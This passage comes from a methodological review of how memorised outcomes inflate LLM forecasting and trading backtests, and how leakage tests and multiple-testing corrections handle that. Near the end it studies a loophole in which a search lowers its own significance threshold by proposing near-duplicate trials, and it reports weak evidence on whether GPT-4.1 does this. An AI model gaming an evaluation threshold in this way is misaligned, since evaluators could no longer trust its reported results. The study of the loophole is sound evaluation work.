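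Roy and colleagues also raised the AUC to 1.000 by adding the distance between the prompt's date and the model's cutoff to the detection score. Detection looked perfect only because they had used the same two dates to define which prompts counted as inside the training period. An evaluator who sees near-perfect detection should check whether the score includes a date.

One weakness of the study is that its prompts were templates, such as the start of a sentence about Apple's closing price on a given day, and nobody knows whether the models were trained on those sentences. If a price dates from before the training cutoff, the model could have seen it, but did not necessarily. The results are therefore evidence against using these scores to screen financial forecasts, but they do not show that membership inference fails on texts known to be in the training data.

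Screening forecasts this way did not improve trading results either. Roy and colleagues reported large gains in the first version of their paper, but withdrew that claim after finding that they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies and not to their own. In the corrected results, dropping the weakest of the seven models worked better than any filter based on the scores.

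## Can the effect of leakage on a score be measured and removed?

An evaluator can use a known training cutoff or a clean control model to estimate how much leakage improved a score, then correct the score by that amount. These methods detected a leak that researchers had planted, but one of them estimated it at twice its true size. On commercial models, they have found signs of leakage in a few cases but have not yet produced a reliable correction for a whole backtest.

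*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) introduced the idea of treating a training cutoff as a natural experiment that compares test items from before and after it. Researchers still often read the whole difference between the two groups as contamination. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions from before their cutoffs, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth when the ranking used only the 94 questions classed as clean. Recency and chance could account for part of both results. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) was more careful. It found that GPT-4.1 scored 1.6 points higher on the earlier group, with an interval from −5.3 to +8.5. Because the groups differed in other ways, the paper did not treat that interval as a limit on contamination.

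### A jump at the cutoff

Zhang and Stadie adapt regression discontinuity, a method economists use when a rule changes sharply at a threshold. A model's legitimate knowledge should thin out gradually as questions get later, whereas its memory of outcomes stops at the training cutoff. A sudden worsening of the loss at the cutoff therefore measures leakage there. If $m(g)$ is the average loss on questions that resolve $g$ days after the cutoff, with negative values for earlier questions, the jump is

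$$J = \lim_{g \downarrow 0} m(g) - \lim_{g \uparrow 0} m(g).$$

In the invented example below, leakage takes 0.05 off the Brier score of every question before the cutoff.

| Time of resolution | Brier score without leakage | Observed Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before cutoff | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Just before cutoff | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Just after cutoff | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Six months after cutoff | 0.22 | 0.22 |

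The observed score averages 0.14 before the cutoff and 0.21 after it, so a simple comparison gives a difference of 0.07. The jump at the cutoff is $0.20 - 0.15 = 0.05$, which is the true effect of leakage, and the other 0.02 comes from recency.

An evaluator can estimate the jump by fitting a line to the losses on each side of the cutoff and comparing the two lines at that point. For forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie instead compare average scores in the 90 days before and after the cutoff. This is simpler, but the estimate still includes a small effect of recency.

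The jump at the cutoff can also understate leakage. Little text exists by the cutoff about events from the weeks just before it, so the model may remember those outcomes poorly. Some later events, such as an election with decisive polls, were nearly settled before the cutoff, which makes questions about them easier and the jump smaller.

### Subtracting a control's change

The other method, difference-in-differences, uses a second model to estimate how much the score would have changed without leakage. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, explain the design using the expansion of Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme, in some states. An economist subtracts the change in insurance coverage in states that did not expand Medicaid from the change in states that did. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that coverage would have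 changed by the same amount in both groups without the expansion.

In a backtest, the target is the model under audit, and the control is a model that cannot have learned the outcomes. The estimate of inflation is

$$B = (m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}})_{\text{target}} - (m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}})_{\text{control}}.$$

Suppose the target is the model in the table, with average scores of 0.14 and 0.21, and the control scores 0.22 and 0.24 on the same questions. The target's score worsened by 0.07 and the control's by 0.02, so $B = 0.05$. The leakage-adjusted score on the earlier questions is then

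$$\text{adjusted loss} = \text{measured loss} + B = 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19.$$

For accuracy, where higher is better, the evaluator subtracts $B$ instead.

The control can be a worse forecaster than the target, because a constant difference in ability cancels out. But without leakage, the performance of both models must change by the same amount between the two periods. This condition is hard to meet because a control that was not trained on the earlier outcomes must have an earlier cutoff than the target, so its knowledge is already out of date in a period when the target's is fresh.

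Evaluators can check whether the two models' scores move in parallel on questions from after both cutoffs, but this does not directly test the earlier period. Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often have little power to detect a difference in trends, so passing one does not establish that the trends are parallel.

### Why paraphrase tests only detect leakage

A cheaper test is to ask a model the same question in several wordings. On ordinary benchmarks, researchers often treat a drop in accuracy after rewording as a sign that the model had memorised the original text, but rewording can change scores for other reasons. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), GPT-4o answered 58.8% of a sample of MMLU questions correctly in their original wording and 67.7% after paraphrasing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also reports changes in both directions and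 concludes that sensitivity to wording can look like contamination.

Rewriting problems can also hide a warning sign of leakage, the drop in scores on problems dated after the training cutoff. In their *Test of Time* experiments, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming-contest problems. The drop largely disappeared, although the underlying problems were the same.

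Zhang and Stadie instead average a model's forecasts over several paraphrases of a question to reduce noise, then measure whether the average forecast $P$ is correlated with its error, $Y - P$. A well-calibrated forecaster's errors shouldn't be correlated with its forecasts. A model that partly remembers the outcomes will look underconfident. For example, if its forecast without memory is always 50% and it puts a weight of 0.5 on memory, it will forecast 75% for events that happen and 25% for those that don't, so the events it rates at 75% will happen every time.

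Under the convex-pull model, with the same memory weight $w$ on every question and an honest forecast equal to the crowd's forecast $c_0$, the covariance is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(P, Y - P) = w(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[c_0(1-c_0)].$$

The covariance cannot be converted into a measure of inflation, because two different amounts of leakage can give the same covariance. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 both make $w(1-w)$ equal to 0.16, but they reduce the honest Brier score by 36% and 96%. The covariance is zero both when there is no leakage and when memorisation is complete.

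Overconfidence pushes the covariance in the opposite direction from leakage and can mask it, so the evaluator has to recalibrate the forecasts on questions known to be free of leakage. When Zhang and Stadie applied the test to the open model Qwen3.5-35B, one method of recalibration gave a significant result and another did not. They had required in advance that the result hold under both, so they treat it as only suggestive.

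### Testing the methods on a planted leak

Zhang and Stadie tested the methods on the twin models from their planted-leak experiment, which were trained on the same documents with the outcomes either stated or removed. They chose questions that resolved before an artificial cutoff in April 2026 and dropped those that the original model already answered correctly with confidence. This left 988 of 1,103 questions.

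One language model wrote the news-style documents and another checked them. The checker had to answer each question correctly from the version that stated the outcome and fail to answer it from the other version. Zhang and Stadie then randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents to each question. Both copies of the model learned about the same topics, so comparing them removes the effect of recency.

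The leaky copy's advantage in Brier score grew with the number of documents, from no significant advantage (−0.003) to 0.04 with 16 documents and 0.063 with 64. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the documents caused the improvement, at least in this model.

For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, adding extra text to the training data of one model in each pair. The added text included benchmark questions repeated up to 256 times. Zhang and Stadie later re-analysed the published results for an 8-billion-parameter pair and found that one copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points.

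An auditor would not have the second copy, so Zhang and Stadie also checked what each twin's scores would have shown on their own.

| Estimate of leakage | Copy trained with outcomes | Copy trained without outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple before-and-after difference | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| Jump within 90 days of the cutoff | 0.052 | 0.012 |

The jump appeared at the right date in the copy with the leak, and there was no jump at an artificial cutoff 120 days earlier. But the simple difference worked just as well. Recency produced almost no difference in the clean copy, so this experiment does not show that the jump is the better measure when recency is strong.

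The jump was also about twice the true inflation, which averaged 0.024 across the 988 questions. Zhang and Stadie break the 0.052 down into 0.025 from memorised outcomes, 0.012 from the small jump that also appeared in the clean copy, and 0.015 from spillover, the leak's effect on questions whose outcomes the model had not memorised. Most planted outcomes were "no", and the resulting bias towards "no" did more harm after the cutoff than before it. If $L$ is the gain from memory just before the cutoff, and $S_{\text{before}}$ and $S_{\text{after}}$ are the gains from spillover on each side, then

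$$J = L + S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}.$$

Harmful spillover after the cutoff makes $S_{\text{after}}$ negative and the jump larger. None of the three parts was statistically significant on its own, so the breakdown is approximate. Still, adding 0.052 to this model's backtest score would have corrected it by more than twice the right amount.

### Did the leak help most on hard questions?

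The convex-pull law predicts that leakage improves the Brier score by $b_0 w(2-w)$, where $b_0$ is the score without leakage and $w$ is the weight the model gives to memory. The largest gains should therefore come on questions the model would otherwise get badly wrong. Zhang and Stadie estimated $w$ from how far the leaky copy's probabilities had moved, then compared the predicted improvements with the actual ones.

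The questions were split into five equal groups by the size of the clean copy's errors. With 64 documents per question, the improvement rose from 0.010 in the group with the smallest errors to 0.128 in the group with the largest. The law's prediction fell within the 95% interval for three of the five groups with 64 documents, and for four with 16. It missed by the most on the hardest questions, where it predicted too much improvement. The weight on memory seems to have been much lower there, at about 0.16 compared with 0.5 on the easier questions.

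This way of sorting could exaggerate the pattern. If the clean copy did badly on a question by chance, the question would count as hard and the leaky copy's advantage would also look large. Zhang and Stadie therefore sorted the questions again by how uncertain the crowd had been before the outcome. The table shows the improvements with 64 documents under both ways of sorting.

| Third of questions | Sorted by clean copy's error: actual | Predicted | Sorted by crowd's uncertainty: actual | Predicted |
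|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| Middle | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Hardest | 0.112 | 0.185 | 0.053 | 0.127 |

Zhang and Stadie consider their conclusion unchanged, but under the second method the hardest questions no longer show the largest effect. With 16 documents, that group showed no improvement (−0.001, against a prediction of 0.125). Leakage did help most where the clean copy was most wrong, but an auditor without a clean copy can't safely assume that scores are most inflated on questions the crowd found uncertain.

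### Auditing commercial models

Zhang and Stadie combined the two methods to test commercial models on 1,646 prediction-market and forecasting-platform questions from ForecastBench. They measured each target model's advantage over control models and tested whether it fell at the target's cutoff. The controls, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, have cutoffs in January 2026 and may also have memorised outcomes. Their leakage cancels out if it is the same before and after the target's cutoff.

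The last column shows each test's minimum detectable effect, which Zhang and Stadie call its power floor.

| Model | Cutoff | Jump in Brier score | 95% interval | Power floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | −0.055 to +0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | +0.022 | −0.092 to +0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | −0.130 to +0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | +0.034 | −0.007 to +0.070 | 0.053 |

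None of the four models had a significant jump at its own cutoff. This does not show that their backtests are free of leakage, because three of the power floors (the smallest jumps the test could reliably detect) are above the 0.063 that 64 planted documents per question produced.

### Two answers for GPT-5.5

A different control gave a different result for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models submitted before questions resolved, so these cannot contain leaked outcomes. When Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with the forecasts of two older OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, its advantage fell by 0.078 at the December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

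The estimates disagree partly because the cross-model controls could have learned many of the same outcomes. Suppose memory improves GPT-5.5's score by 0.08 on questions from before its cutoff. Suppose it also improves the controls' scores by 0.05 on all of those questions, but on only half of the later ones. The controls' average gain then falls by 0.025 at the cutoff, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 is $0.08 - 0.025 = 0.055$. The archived forecasts have no gain from memory to subtract.

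The cross-model comparison is also less precise, because models from different companies vary more in which questions they do well on. The two intervals overlap between 0.057 and 0.070, so both results could reflect the same true effect.

The larger estimate, 0.078, rests on only 60 questions that resolved before the cutoff, compared with 339 after it. The same test also showed a significant jump of 0.030 on April 1, 2026, where GPT-5.5 has no cutoff. In related checks, jumps at dates without a cutoff reached 0.048 in size. An interval that excludes zero is therefore weaker evidence here than usual, though 0.078 is still well above all of these jumps.

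A gradual change in GPT-5.5's advantage over the older models is an unlikely explanation. The advantage would have had to shrink by 0.026 points a month to bring the lower end of the interval to zero. It shrank by only 0.0015 points a month on questions after the cutoff, with an interval from a fall of 0.0062 to a rise of 0.0031. This check can't cover the months before the cutoff, because any leakage would affect the trend there.

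Shifting the assumed cutoff gave mixed support. If the documented date is right, moving the cutoff 30 days later should have reduced the jump to 0.036, and the result was 0.037. Moving it 60 days earlier should have given 0.042 but gave −0.017, with only 18 questions before the assumed date. Overall, the results are good evidence of leakage near GPT-5.5's cutoff but a poor guide to its size. With the same archived-forecast design, GPT-5.4 showed no significant jump (+0.037).

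### Dated coding problems

The methods gave clearer results on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming contest problems. A model could have trained on a published solution only if the contest took place before the model's training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with models that had cutoffs in 2025, after the contests.

GPT-4o's advantage on these problems fell by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model's advantage changed significantly at any other date tested. When Zhang and Stadie grouped the problems by difficulty, GPT-4o's drop remained significant, but Claude's shrank to 7.9 points and narrowly missed significance.

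Newer models did not show the same pattern. GPT-5-Mini and Kimi-K2-0905 had jumps close to zero, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 had larger jumps in April and May 2024 than at its July cutoff. GPT-5 had a significant jump of 11.9 points in the opposite direction from what leakage would produce. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to the control models, which did better on later problems while GPT-5 did not. A mismatch of that size in the other direction would have looked like severe leakage.

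### How the control can create or hide leakage

A weak control can lead an evaluator to overestimate leakage because the control's performance may hardly depend on how recent a question is. In the invented example, a control that always answers 50% scores 0.25 in both periods. Its change is zero, so subtracting it leaves the leakage estimate at 0.07, which wrongly includes the 0.02 due to recency.

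Zhang and Stadie illustrate this with Qwen3.5-35B, using a dividing date of July 2025. Its Brier score relative to the crowd was 0.060 better on earlier questions than on later ones. Subtracting the same difference for GPT-5, which they had chosen in advance as the best-matched control, left 0.020. Using GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model with a 2021 cutoff, as the control instead left 0.055.

The estimate clearly depends on the choice of control, but the results do not show that the control's weakness is the cause. The runner-up control, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is a strong model, yet it left 0.050, almost as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo. All three intervals also include zero and overlap heavily.

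GPT-5 was not a close match for Qwen either. On recent questions that neither model could have memorised, Qwen's advantage over GPT-5 shrank by 0.015 points a month. Over the nine and a half months between the average dates of the two groups, a trend that size would add 0.14 to the leakage estimate, seven times the estimate Zhang and Stadie report. They measured the trend in later months, so they use it only to infer that the mismatch probably made leakage look larger.

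For other models in the same test, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, the results do not rule out an opposite trend large enough to hide leakage of 0.05. Qwen's result has a further weakness because the model's training may have continued into 2026. Leakage that affected questions from before and after July 2025 equally would cancel out, whichever control was used.

Simpler comparisons between model generations have the same problem. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) tests whether the currency forecasts of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which have different training cutoffs, diverge after the older model's cutoff. If GPT-4o forecasts better in that period, it may be recalling exchange rates, or its more recent knowledge may help it interpret the economic news.

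### Why a jump doesn't correct a whole backtest

A jump in scores at the training cutoff measures leakage only for events near the cutoff. Older outcomes may be easier to recall because people have written more about them, or harder because they got less coverage. To use the jump to correct a whole backtest, an evaluator has to estimate how the model would have scored on much older questions without leakage. One way is to fit a curve to the scores on events after the cutoff and extend it backwards.

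Estimating the correction by fitting a curve failed on the coding problems. For one version of GPT-4o, the correction ranged from −17.5 to +10.2 percentage points, depending on the curve and the period used to fit it. Zhang and Stadie also tried an older GPT-4 version as a control, because its training ended before any of the contests. The control gave estimates of 14.5 to 16.8 points, but its performance over time was only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's (0.36 to 0.39). They therefore report the jumps without adjusting the models' overall scores.

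A pair of dated models with similar abilities and different cutoffs would be a better reference. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison with small models that forecast share returns from past returns. A separate model exists for each year-end cutoff, so the researchers could replace a clean model with one trained on one to three more years of data without changing anything else in the forecast.

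The later models usually did worse. With US training data, their average squared error was higher in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecasting horizon. Adding one more year of legitimate data reduced the error by 0.72% of a simple historical average's error, while adding the first year of later data increased it by 5.65%.

The algebra shows how this can happen. If $e$ is the clean model's error and $r$ is the change in the forecast from later training, the squared error changes by

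$$(e-r)^2 - e^2 = r^2 - 2er.$$

Later training improves accuracy only if the changes it makes to the forecasts remove more error than they add. They always do when the model remembers the outcome and its forecast moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards it ($r = we$, with $w$ between 0 and 1). A model that has learned patterns from a later market may change its forecasts just as much without bringing them closer to the outcomes.

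These models work from return histories, with no company name or headline to prompt recall, so language models may benefit more from later data. Chen and colleagues found a small median improvement for US forecasts when they used global instead of US training data. If a model was trained on later data, its backtest therefore does not simulate real-time forecasting, but that alone does not show that the score was too good.

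## Do multiple-testing corrections catch recalled outcomes?

Multiple-testing corrections do not catch recalled outcomes. They estimate how good the best of many attempts would look by luck and reject results that don't clearly exceed that level. Recall improves a model's results on past events for a reason other than luck, so a forecast that depends on it can pass. Evaluators still need the corrections, because a test without leakage can mislead if someone tried hundreds of prompts or trading rules and reported only the best.

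### How searching creates apparent skill

Suppose an evaluator compares 20 new prompts with a standard one, and none of them is really better. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly, since five models, ten prompts and four ways of filtering the questions make 200.

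The usual score for a trading rule is the Sharpe ratio ($SR$), which is the rule's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Researchers often subtract the return on a safe asset first. To convert a daily Sharpe ratio to an annual one, they multiply it by $\sqrt{252}$, because a year has about 252 trading days. A rule that earns 0.05% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.05, or about 0.8 a year.

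The annual Sharpe ratio of a useless trading rule has a standard error of roughly 1 after one year of data and 0.45 after five. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues warn that researchers with five years of daily data should try no more than 45 variations of a strategy. Over those five years, the best of 45 useless variations would on average have a Sharpe ratio of about 1, slightly higher than the 0.95 of the portfolio that He and colleagues built with ChronoGPT-Instruct.

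### What each correction compares

Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one false positive in a set of tests. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. With five tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by five, the next by four, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the procedure raises it to match.

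*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure when testing whether a language model could predict S&P 500 share prices from company news. The adjustment raised the smallest of its five main p-values from 0.054, just above the 5% threshold, to 0.269, and the next smallest from 0.213 to 0.853.

White's Reality Check (2000) tests only the best strategy while accounting for all the strategies tried, as Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*. The researcher shifts every strategy's average lead over a benchmark to zero, resamples the dates many times, and records the largest lead in each resample. The best strategy's actual lead has to exceed most of these largest leads, which arise by chance. All strategies share the same resampled dates, so the test allows for strategies that rise and fall together.

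White's test treats even a terrible strategy as if it had matched the benchmark, so adding bad strategies to a search can make it harder for a good one to pass. Hansen's Superior Predictive Ability test (2005) reduces this problem by adjusting the comparison.

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) apply the same idea to a whole literature. Researchers have tested hundreds of factors, which are characteristics that supposedly predict share returns. According to Yin and colleagues, Harvey, Liu and Zhu recommend that a new factor should have a t-statistic of at least 3.0 instead of the usual 2.0. If a factor has no real effect, a single test gives a t-statistic beyond 2.0 in either direction about 4.6% of the time, and beyond 3.0 about 0.3% of the time.

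The probability of backtest overfitting is how often the strategy that performs best on one part of a backtest does no better than the median candidate on the rest. The researcher divides the backtest into, say, 16 blocks of time, picks the best strategy on eight of them and finds its rank on the other eight, then repeats this for all 12,870 ways to choose the eight blocks. The measure depends only on rank, so it can be low even if every candidate loses money.

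### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced a correction for two causes of inflated performance: selecting the best of many trials, and returns that don't follow a normal distribution. It starts with the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ useless strategies would reach on average:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\,\big[0.423\,z_1 + 0.577\,z_2\big].$$

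Here $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials. A draw from a normal distribution lands more than $z_1$ standard deviations above the mean with probability $1/N$, and more than $z_2$ above it with probability $1/(eN)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - a\,SR + \frac{k-1}{4}SR^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into the probability of a normal draw below that point, $T$ is the number of returns, $a$ is their skewness and $k$ is their kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme returns are. The result lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually require at least 0.95. Despite its name, it is a confidence level rather than a Sharpe ratio.

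Dehkordi and colleagues had recorded 545 trials when they evaluated their trading strategies on 139 days of returns. For a useless strategy, the variance of the daily Sharpe ratio is about $1/138$, so $\sqrt{V} \approx 0.085$. The expression in square brackets is

$$0.423 \times 2.91 + 0.577 \times 3.21 \approx 3.08.$$

Multiplying the two gives a threshold of 0.26 per day, or roughly 4.1 a year. The strategy that came closest had a Sharpe ratio of 1.50 a year after costs, or 0.094 per day. If its returns were roughly normal, the formula gives

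$$DSR \approx \Phi\big((0.094 - 0.263) \times \sqrt{138}\big) \approx 0.024,$$

which matches the published figure. As a single planned test, with $SR_0 = 0$, the same strategy would have scored about 0.87.

### Choosing the best prompt

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) used Brier scores to compare many forecasting prompts with a control prompt. Before correction, six prompts were significantly better than the control and one was significantly worse. None of these differences remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

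Suppose an evaluator tries 50 prompts on 200 questions, and the difference in Brier score between each prompt and the standard one has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. The standard error of each average difference is $0.15/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.011$. With $N = 50$, the expression in square brackets is about 2.28, so the best of 50 useless prompts would appear to improve the Brier score by about 0.024. That is more than the gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters in late 2025.

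This calculation assumes that errors are independent across prompts, but forecasts from the same model on the same questions usually have similar errors. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling questions and keeping all the forecasts for each question together. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) resampled 965 questions this way 2,000 times to compare trained versions of a model with the original. For a version of White's test, the evaluator would subtract each prompt's average advantage on the original set of questions from its average advantage in each resample, then record the largest difference in that resample.

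### Why recall passes

A forecaster's apparent advantage in a backtest has three possible sources:

$$\text{apparent advantage} = \text{skill} + \text{leakage} + \text{luck}.$$

Multiple-testing corrections estimate how large an advantage luck could produce. An advantage above that level passes the correction, whether it comes from skill or leakage.

In the prompt example, trying a million prompts instead of 50 would raise the threshold only from 0.024 to 0.052. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, 64 planted documents per question improved the Brier score by 0.063. If a prompt improved the score by that much because it drew out more memory than the standard prompt, the improvement would, on average, still exceed the higher threshold. Testing on 800 questions instead of 200 would halve the threshold without reducing the leakage, so leakage would pass even more easily.

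The probability of backtest overfitting also fails to catch recalled outcomes. If a model remembers outcomes from the whole backtest, the prompt that best elicits them will tend to perform best on both halves of the data, so the estimated probability will be low.

Searching over prompts can also select for leakage. Asai and colleagues found that some prompts suppress hindsight much better than others, so an evaluator who chooses the prompt with the best backtest score may be choosing the one that suppresses hindsight least.

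*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar case from an automated search for trading rules. Only one of 138 hypotheses about hourly bitcoin contracts on the prediction market Kalshi formally passed, and it relied on trading volume from the same period it was supposed to predict. This was an error in the input data rather than recall by a model, but it shows how a strict filter can reject chance results and still pass one caused by leakage.

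### A planted look-ahead rule

Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, tested this by giving a trading rule access to the next day's returns. The test used 453 large US stocks, with 2017–2021 as the design period and 2022–2025 as the held-out period. Language models also searched for strategies using only past prices and trading volumes. Each model proposed 100 candidates and saw results only from the design period.

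| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, design period | Sharpe ratio, held-out period | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted look-ahead rule | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |
| Best strategy from GPT-4.1 | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Best strategy from Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.18 |
| Holding an S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

The planted rule passed the deflated Sharpe ratio test with the highest possible score. Gençay reports that it also passed the test for backtest overfitting. No realistic number of trials would have changed the deflated Sharpe result. In GPT-4.1's search, 102 trials produced a threshold of 1.21. With the same spread between trials, raising the threshold to 34.7 would take more than $10^{1000}$ trials.

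The planted rule is an extreme case, and Gençay presents it as a counterexample to the idea that statistics alone can catch leakage, not as a model of ordinary errors. A strategy with a subtler leak might fail these tests, but only because the leak's effect was too small to distinguish from luck. A Sharpe ratio of 35 would also make any reviewer suspicious, whereas recall may raise a Sharpe ratio from 1 to 2 and look like a good strategy.

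The held-out period did not expose the planted rule because the rule's leak continued through that period. A language model cannot recall events from after its training cutoff, so only held-out data from after the cutoff can expose recall.

Gençay's tests covered several more searches, and none of the strategies that the language models found passed. GPT-4.1's best strategy had a higher Sharpe ratio than the S&P 500 fund in the design period, but it earned only 4.7% over the four held-out years, while the fund earned 51.5%. Its estimated probability of overfitting was just 0.01, because it still ranked well among mostly losing candidates. In five smaller searches, the chosen strategies all made money in the held-out period, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but their deflated Sharpe ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29.

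A useful strategy can still fail these tests. The t-statistic of a Sharpe ratio is roughly the annual ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. A true ratio of 0.6 therefore needs about 11 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2, so four years of held-out data are too few to confirm a moderate advantage.

### Overfitting without leakage

An extensive search can still produce a misleading result when later information is kept out of the test. In *Hard to Fool*, Zhang describes a rule for selling same-day options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. A language model proposed the rule in its thirteenth run. The rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 in the period used for discovery and 3.34 in a separate validation period, and it passed every check in both. Its Sharpe ratio was only 0.26 in a final period that the system could open just once.

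Dehkordi and colleagues saw the same thing when they looked for conditions under which their models predicted best. They tested 75 combinations of model and condition, and eight passed a strict rule on two quarters of validation data. Trading strategies based on the eight effects had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 before costs. In the test period, five of the effects changed direction and the other three were small.

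A collapse like this can be hard to distinguish from the drop that occurs when a model can no longer recall outcomes. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites a study called *Profit Mirage*, which found that the Sharpe ratios of trading agents fell by 51% to 62% after the training cutoff. Recall could explain the fall, but so could overfitting if the developers had tuned their agents on the earlier period.

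Multiple-testing corrections can show how much of an agent's performance before the cutoff luck could explain. If its Sharpe ratio was far above the threshold before the cutoff and near zero afterward, overfitting is an unlikely explanation. The evaluator would still have to separate recall from outdated knowledge and changes in the market.

### Counting every trial

All these corrections need an accurate count of trials, and researchers often have to reconstruct it from memory. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) estimates that its developers tried about 50 configurations and gives an annual Sharpe ratio threshold of 0.93. It reports a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.978 for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.63 over 756 days. But putting its published figures into the formula gives only about 0.88, which would not pass. The paper describes preventing look-ahead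 as more important than any later statistical adjustment.

In his separate audit of 91 papers, Zhang found that 39 of the 75 with a trading test did not discuss how many alternatives the researchers had tried. Another six mentioned the issue without giving a number, 23 gave a count and seven adjusted a result for multiple testing. But 13 of the 23 counts referred to repeated runs of one configuration with different random seeds, which show how much the results vary by chance, not how many ideas the researchers tried. Only five of the 75 papers included trading costs, a control for leakage and a trial count.

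An automated system can run hundreds of backtests before anyone sees a result, but it can also record every one in a trial ledger. In Gençay's system, every strategy must go through the same evaluation software, which adds it to the ledger. Zhang's system also records rejected proposals and crashes, and links each entry to the previous one with a cryptographic code so that anyone can detect deleted or edited entries.

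The threshold rises slowly with the number of trials. Dehkordi and colleagues' ledger grew from 545 trials to 1,620 after more exploratory analysis, which would raise the threshold for the same 139 days only from about 0.26 to 0.29 per day. Leaving out a few trials therefore does little harm, but treating the best result of a large search as a single planned test removes the threshold entirely.

Many recorded trials are also near-duplicates. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, found that about 100 strategies proposed by a language model behaved like six to eight independent ones. Correcting for the full count makes the test stricter than necessary. Gençay still recommends the full count during a search, because adjusting for similarity would let a model lower the threshold by proposing more copies.

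### When a search can lower its own threshold

Researchers usually apply these corrections after a search is over. In the same study, Gençay built the correction into the search. After each trial, the system recalculated $SR_0$, the threshold from the deflated Sharpe ratio, using all the trials so far, and it accepted a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio exceeded that threshold.

This creates a loophole. A new trial raises the count $N$, but if its Sharpe ratio is close to the average, it also reduces the variance $V$. When there are already $N$ trials, adding one at exactly the average changes the threshold by a proportion of about

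$$-\frac{1}{2N}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\ln N}\right).$$

With 100 trials, adding another mediocre one lowers the threshold by about 0.4%. A researcher can therefore make their best strategy look more convincing by testing many slight variations of an average one.

Gençay confirmed the effect by adding 30 near-duplicates to each of 12 recorded searches, which lowered the threshold by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio. Setting a minimum variance in advance limited the fall to 0.05, and a rule that the threshold can never go down prevented it completely.

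There is only weak evidence that language models exploit the loophole by themselves. When GPT-4.1 could see the threshold, 69% of its proposals were near-duplicates, compared with 65% when it saw only the raw results. With a threshold that could not fall, the share was 64%. Each figure is the median of only three runs.

When the correction was built into the search as a threshold, 36 of 37 searches reported that they had found nothing convincing, while all 16 searches without one reported a strategy. The 95% interval for the held-out Sharpe ratio included zero for every selected strategy, with or without a threshold. But the study did not include a strategy known to work, so it can't show how often the threshold would reject a good one. The threshold also doesn't protect against leakage, because it comes from the same formula that the planted look-ahead rule had passed.

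### Trials that nobody counted

A language model that has read about successful strategies may bring the results of other people's searches into a backtest. For example, if it proposes buying recent winners, it may be repeating an idea that researchers selected after decades of tests on overlapping data, but a trial ledger would record the proposal as one trial.

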